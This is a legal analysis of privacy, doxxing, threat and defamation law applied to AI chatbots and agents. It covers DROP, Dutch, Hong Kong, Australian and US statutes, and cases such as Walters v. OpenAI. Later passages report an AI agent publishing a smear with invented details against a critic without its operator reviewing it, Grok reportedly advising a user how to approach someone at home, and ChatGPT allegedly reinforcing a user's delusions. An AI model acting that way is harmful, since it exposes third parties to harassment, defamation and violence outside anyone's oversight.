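Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their information. California's Delete Act required the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, to build the system, called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) defines data brokers as businesses that gather and sell personal information people didn't give them directly. CalPrivacy counts more than 600 active brokers and said in July that over 325,000 people had signed up, less than 1% of the state's population.

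Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* explains that brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days. They must also keep a list of people who have asked, so that they don't collect or sell the same information again. If a broker can't match a request to a record, it must at least treat the request as an instruction not to sell the person's data. The first 90 days ended in late October, and Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reports that CalPrivacy planned to review how brokers had handled the requests.

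Brokers' data can include inferences about a person's income, hobbies or politics, so DROP can remove some profiles as well as raw facts. It can also remove addresses from people-search sites, which chatbots may draw on. But brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public, and property records often include home addresses.

DROP probably doesn't apply to an AI company that looks Ines up for a user, unless the company also sells personal information as a broker. It doesn't apply to her posts on the platform where she wrote them. People may also have to provide more data to get their data deleted, since CalPrivacy says that details such as a phone's advertising ID can improve matches with brokers' records. Most Americans outside California have nothing comparable. According to Leavitt's *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for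 Residents*, only Oregon, Texas and Vermont also require brokers to register.

### The dispute over scraping

Solove and Hartzog see scraping as incompatible with most of the principles behind privacy law. A scraper takes data without consent and often without notice, keeps far more than it needs, and uses it for purposes the people who posted it never expected. Deletion rights come too late to undo this. Solove and Hartzog would allow scraping when it serves the public interest, so a company would need a better justification than being able to access the page.

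Defenders of open access worry about who would decide what is in the public interest. In 2021, Facebook shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but the Commission said it did not. A broad ban on scraping would give platforms a much stronger justification for blocking such research. The judges in *hiQ* also warned that letting companies control access to public data could create information monopolies.

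Archives are a harder case. In August 2025, Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies were using the archive to get around Reddit's restrictions. Reddit also objected that the archive kept posts after users had deleted them. Blocking the archive could help Ines if she deleted her comment, but it would deprive historians of a record of how people argued about a housing scheme.

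Exceptions for particular users can ease the conflict. The GDPR makes allowances for research and journalism, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data for studying risks to society. To get this access, researchers have to meet conditions on independence, funding and data security. A local reporter who wants to know whether one landlord is behind several anonymous accounts would probably not qualify for it.

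## Doxxing laws, threats and legal liability

Data protection law mostly regulates organisations, and it may not apply to the man with the grudge as long as he keeps his profile of Ines to himself. Doxxing laws are written for individuals like him, but most of them punish publishing information about a person, and a chatbot can tell him what he wants to know privately.

### Five doxxing laws

| Law | What the person does | Intent or manner | Result required |
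|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2021 | Discloses personal data without consent | Intends harm such as harassment, or is reckless about it | None for the lesser offence, actual harm for the greater |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Obtains, spreads or makes available personal data | Intends to frighten someone, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work | None |
| Australia, 2024 | Makes personal data available by phone or internet | Does so in a way reasonable people would find menacing or harassing | None |
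| Illinois, 2024 | Publishes identifying information without consent | Intends harm or harassment, and knows or recklessly ignores that death, injury or stalking is likely | Serious distress, fear, financial loss or disruption of the victim's life |
| California, 2025 | Distributes identifying information or a harassing message about someone electronically | Intends to make them fear for their safety, and wants a third party to harass or injure them imminently | Harm, if the victim sues |

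Hong Kong's lesser doxxing offence carries up to two years in prison and the greater one up to five, according to the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data's *Personal Data (Privacy) (Amendment) Ordinance 2021 Implementation Guideline* (2021). The greater offence is harder to prove because a court will generally want expert evidence of psychological harm. Under the ordinance, as published by the Privacy Commissioner, disclosing data includes disclosing information inferred from it. So the man could commit an offence by telling the neighbours when Ines is away, even though she never published her timetable.

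The first person sentenced under the new doxxing offence got eight months in prison, according to the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data's *First Sentencing Case of the New Doxxing Offence* (2022). The Commissioner's *A 27-year-old Female Convicted and Sentenced for Doxxing a Pet Seller* (2024) describes a much smaller dispute, which ended in a two-week suspended sentence and a fine of HK$500.

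Australia's doxxing law, the *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), received assent on 10 December 2024. The basic offence carries a maximum sentence of six years, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Criminal Offences Relating to Doxxing in Australia are Broader than Required*. A second offence covers people targeted because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Moray & Agnew's *Doxxing privacy laws with criminal implications* explains that personal data can be as little as a name or photograph, but that harassment must be serious enough to make someone fear for their safety or limit their daily life.

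The Illinois General Assembly's *Civil Liability for Doxing Act* lets victims sue for damages and ask a court to stop further publication, but Illinois doesn't make doxxing a crime. Losing time at work or changing the route to work can count as a substantial disruption of someone's life. But the published information must itself identify the victim, so a description such as "a pharmacy worker on the northern bus route" might not be enough. California also allows lawsuits and has a separate criminal offence with a similar definition.

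### When asking is already an offence

Only the Dutch law clearly covers the man while he is still collecting facts. The bill's explanatory memorandum, Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022), says that gathering someone's personal data is enough if the purpose is to intimidate them. The offence can involve a relative's data, such as the name of a child's sports club, and the victim need not feel afraid. The memorandum mentions victims whose harassers had shared the times and routes of their dog walks, which is similar in detail to what the man knows about Ines.

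Dutch prosecutors treat gathering data as the least serious form of doxing. Under the prosecution service's sentencing guideline, *Richtlijn voor strafvordering doxing* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023), the starting point for a first offence against one ordinary person is a €300 fine for obtaining the data and a €500 fine for sharing it in a closed chat group. If the sharing frightens the victim, the starting point is 32 hours of community service. The guideline is stricter when the victim is a mayor, police officer or journalist, among others.

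The memorandum concedes that police will almost never detect someone who collects data alone on the internet, and that the person's intent will be hard to prove. Looking up a colleague's phone number during a quarrel isn't an offence, but it might be if the person had also compiled a list of people they fundamentally disagreed with and researched methods of intimidation.

A chatbot could make such cases easier to prove, because its developer may have a record of both the search and the reason for it. If the man typed that he wanted to scare Ines, that message would be the best evidence against him. He might be prosecuted even if the chatbot refused to help, since Dutch law also punishes attempts that fail for reasons outside the offender's control. But police would first need a reason to look for the record, and no company would have one if he ran the model on his own computer.

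The known Dutch prosecutions concern people spreading material, not searching privately. *Prosecutor demands 2 months in prison in doxing case* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2024) describes a defendant who posted a prosecutor's photograph, address and phone number on X. He did so in December 2023, days before the doxxing law took effect, so the court had to consider whether the law applied to him. *Taakstraf van tachtig uur voor oud-politicus Geert Dales* (Bouwman, 2026) reports a sentence of 80 hours' community service for insult, defamation and doxxing combined.

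Under the other four laws, the man doesn't commit doxxing by reading a private answer, because he hasn't disclosed or published anything. The AI company arguably has, because its model gave him the information. In Hong Kong, though, a prosecutor would have to show that the company intended harm or was reckless about it, which would be difficult if the man's questions looked innocent. In Australia, an answer that Ines never learns about is unlikely to count as menacing or harassing towards her.

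Illinois excludes most private messages to one person from its definition of publishing. If the man forwards the answer to a group chat of forty people, the exclusion no longer applies. California's definition of doxxing fits an attempt to get others to harass Ines better than it fits a threatening message sent only to her.

### Threats and stalking in the United States

The leading American case on threats is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). A man sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he opened new accounts and kept writing. Some messages suggested he was watching her, and in others he wished her dead. She became afraid to go out alone and cancelled performances.

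Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he knew his messages would sound threatening. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to set aside the conviction. It held that the First Amendment requires prosecutors to show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the speaker wanted to frighten the recipient or planned to carry out the threat.

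Someone who sends a threat written by an AI model has still sent a threat. If he asks for a message that will terrify the recipient, reads it and sends it, his request shows more than recklessness. The case is harder if he asks for a firm complaint and sends the draft without reading it. If the draft contains a violent sentence, he may have been careless, but he didn't consciously disregard a risk he never noticed, which recklessness requires.

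A user who asks a chatbot to write a threat but never sends it has probably not made one. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges over emails in which two men had discussed violence against women and girls, because the men hadn't sent the emails to intimidate anyone. A draft that only a chatbot and its user have seen is even less likely to count as a threat. Police could still use the draft as evidence if the user later acted on it.

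The federal stalking law can cover messages that frighten Ines without threatening violence. The sender must intend to harass or intimidate her, and the messages must cause, or be reasonably expected to cause, substantial emotional distress. The law also requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. One note probably isn't enough, but a note followed by a message to her employer might be. Dutch doxxing law doesn't require a course of conduct, so a single act can be an offence.

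Federal prosecutors used the stalking law against the Massachusetts man whose chatbots posed as his victim. They didn't need a special rule for AI, because he had chosen the victim, supplied her details and set up the chatbots.

### Who counts as a public figure

A smear can be defamation, which generally means a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, what the victim must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) held that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures.

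*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) concerned a magazine that had falsely called a lawyer a communist after he represented the family of a young man shot by the police. The Supreme Court held that he was a private figure, despite his part in a widely reported case, and that states could let private people sue over careless falsehoods. It reasoned that public figures can usually get a rebuttal into the press and have chosen to risk public attention. Some people are famous enough to be public figures for all purposes, while others are public figures only in connection with a controversy they entered to influence its outcome.

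Ines would probably need to prove only negligence, because one pseudonymous comment is weak grounds for calling her a public figure. She did try to influence a public controversy when she defended the housing scheme, but a story that she leaves her son alone has nothing to do with housing.

The woman filmed losing her temper with a bus driver doesn't fit the public-figure test well, because she didn't seek attention and may have no way to answer her critics. In *Gertz*, the Court allowed that somebody might become a public figure involuntarily, but called such cases exceedingly rare. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), it added that people accused of defamation can't turn the claimant into a public figure through their own publicity, which should help her against whoever made the video famous.

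A court can still find that someone is an involuntary public figure, as an appeals court did in *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985) with an air traffic controller who had been on duty when a plane crashed. A court might likewise decide that the bus video had started a real public debate, perhaps about how passengers treat drivers. These cases don't give a dependable answer to a model that has to decide within seconds whether she is a public figure.

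European courts weigh several factors and rely less heavily on a single classification. In *Axel Springer v. Germany* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights weighed freedom of expression against privacy. It considered how much an article contributed to public debate, how well known its subject was, how the person had behaved towards the press, and how the publisher had got the information. It also considered the article's accuracy, form and consequences, and the severity of the penalty. The publisher won, partly because the article concerned a well-known actor's arrest in a public place.

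This approach suits the woman on the bus better, because a court could allow a newspaper to discuss the incident but not to name her employer. Unlike defamation law, it can also protect her from true statements. Its weakness is that a small publisher may not know how a court will rule until after an expensive lawsuit.

### False statements by chatbots

Under defamation law, telling a falsehood to one other person can count as publishing it. A chatbot's false answer to a single user could therefore be defamatory, although most doxxing laws would not cover a true answer given in the same way. To sue, Ines would first have to find out about the false answer.

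In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a ChatGPT answer that falsely described him as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, hadn't believed the answer and soon confirmed that it was false. The court also found no evidence of negligence, actual malice or financial harm.

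The case is a weak guide to what would happen if a neighbour asked about Ines, believed a false answer and repeated it. Ines is a private individual, and she could suffer harm. But she would need to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and a model's occasional errors don't prove that. Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) suggests she would have a clearer claim if the company learned of a specific false statement and did nothing reasonable to stop its model from repeating it.

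The activist Robby Starbuck said he had given Meta such a warning before suing over its chatbot's false claims linking him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided what the warning required it to do. A warning from Ines might work for a falsehood with fixed wording, but a model can phrase the same accusation in many ways.

### The dispute over Section 230

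American websites are usually not liable for what their users write. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". That term includes anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

If the man posts a smear about Ines on a forum, Section 230 protects the forum. It seems less likely to protect the company whose model composed the smear, because the company's own product created the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. OpenAI didn't rely on it in *Walters*.

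AI companies can argue that Section 230 protects them. Courts have applied it to search engines that display extracts from other people's pages, as in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), and a chatbot's answer may do much the same. A company could also argue that a user who demands a smear is the one who created it.

These arguments work best when a chatbot repeats what someone else wrote. A chatbot that quotes Ines's joke about her sleep acts much like a search engine. But if it works out when she is away from home, no website or user supplied that conclusion, so the protection is probably weakest for inferences, which search engines rarely produce.

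### Negligence and defective products

Even if an AI company lost Section 230 protection, Ines would still need a legal claim to hold it liable. A defamation claim would fail if every fact in a profile of her was true. She could instead argue that the company was negligent in letting its model profile people for strangers, or that the model was a defective product.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in a suit over a teenager's suicide. The judge wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled before the court decided the main questions.

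That case concerned a user, but Ines has never used the man's chatbot. A closer comparison is a suit that the estate of a Connecticut woman filed against OpenAI in December 2025, after her son killed her. The estate alleged that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that she was plotting against him. To win, the estate has to show that an AI company owes a duty of care to people its users may harm.

Ines would also have to prove that the model made a difference. The company could reply that the man would have found the same facts with a search engine, and that might be true when the facts came from five public posts. Her case would be stronger if she had reported him and the company had let the model keep answering his questions. It would be stronger still if the model had told him how to approach her at home, as Grok reportedly told a user in the case of the Minneapolis lawyer.

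In *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), the Rechtbank Amsterdam, a Dutch court, prohibited Grok and X from generating and spreading sexualised "undressing" images and child sexual abuse material. The ban covers images of people living in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there. A similar order against profiles of people based on their posts would be harder to write, because a reporter or a stalker could use the same summary.

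US regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to produce documents and testimony. These powers suit a case where a company promises that its model protects strangers' privacy but knows that it doesn't. Even a successful case could leave Ines without compensation, because the main result might be an order for the company to change its practices.

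### Operators and hosting platforms

An operator can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, which is not a legal person and has no money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

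These rules work best for civil claims based on carelessness. Criminal laws on threats and doxxing usually require a guilty state of mind, and when an agent threatens someone without being asked to, there may be no person who had that state of mind. An operator who sees the first threat and lets the agent continue is in a worse legal position because they now know the risk.

Hosting platforms have stronger protection from liability in the United States than in Europe or Hong Kong. US federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but it has no equivalent rule for a home address or a profile of someone's routine. In the Netherlands, a platform isn't normally guilty of doxxing that its users commit, but the Tweede Kamer memorandum says it can become liable if it knows about unlawful material and fails to act. The victim can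 ask a civil court to order the platform to hand over the poster's name and address. Hong Kong's regulator can order doxxing material removed, and ignoring its notice is an offence.

### Who would be liable for MJ Rathbun's post

MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh probably wasn't doxxing under most of these laws. It used his name and his public record as a volunteer, and its main purpose was to criticise him. An Illinois court would ask whether the operator intended harm and either knew or recklessly ignored that violence or stalking was likely. Dutch prosecutors would need to prove that the operator wanted to intimidate Shambaugh. If the operator's account is true, the operator's conduct probably meets neither test.

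Australia's test might be easier to meet because it depends on how reasonable people would see the post. They would still have to find it menacing or harassing, which is a stricter standard than finding it unfair. A prosecutor would also need to connect its publication to the operator, who says they did not read the post before it was published.

A defamation claim over the words "insecurity" and "hypocrisy" would be difficult because they are closer to opinions than to facts that a court can test. The invented details might be actionable if they harmed Shambaugh's reputation, but a court might treat him as a public figure in the dispute about AI-written code. He would then have to prove actual malice, and it isn't obvious whose knowledge would count when software wrote the falsehood.

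Negligence describes the operator's conduct better, because the operator told an agent to push back against critics, gave it a blog and didn't review what it published. But courts are wary of letting plaintiffs use negligence to avoid the First Amendment's limits on defamation claims. Section 230 would probably protect GitHub from liability for hosting the link. The model's developer could argue that the operator had changed the agent's instructions and switched between several companies' models. The switching would make it hard even to establish whose model wrote the post.

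The Ars Technica article is easier to judge, because an established publisher couldn't defend false quotations by saying that an AI tool produced them. Shambaugh would still have to show that the quotations harmed him, and the quick retraction might limit any damages he won.

### Free-speech objections

People sometimes have good reasons to publish someone's personal details to pressure them. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), activists in Chicago accused an estate agent of frightening white homeowners into selling. They handed out leaflets with his home phone number and urged people to call him. The Supreme Court lifted an order against the leaflets, even though the activists clearly meant to make him uncomfortable.

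A doxxing law can be unconstitutional even if it requires a bad motive. In *Sheehan v. Gregoire* (2003), a federal court struck down a Washington state law against publishing police officers' home addresses and other details with intent to harm or intimidate. The man who challenged it ran a website critical of the police and had collected the information from public sources. Illinois addresses this risk by exempting constitutionally protected speech and protest, but its exemptions and strict intent requirement would also make it harder for Ines to win.

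The journalists' union raised a related objection to the Dutch bill. Good reporting often hinders powerful people in their work, and the union feared that officials would file complaints to discourage it. The government replied that a reporter's purpose is to inform the public, and it dropped a separate public-interest defence as unnecessary. That interpretation should protect most reporters from conviction, but they could still be investigated to establish their purpose. Hong Kong's law does have a defence for news reporting, but the accused has to produce evidence for it.

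Australia's law has no specific exemption for journalists or whistleblowers, which Sydney Criminal Lawyers argue could interfere with political communication. Its defenders can answer that ordinary reporting isn't menacing or harassing. That is less reassuring for someone who publishes a name in anger, and victims often have reason to be angry. The Dutch memorandum gives, as an example of possible doxxing, a crime victim who spreads a suspect's full name on social media to frighten the suspect or cause them serious trouble. If Ines named the man online and urged people to confront him, she could be the one police investigate.
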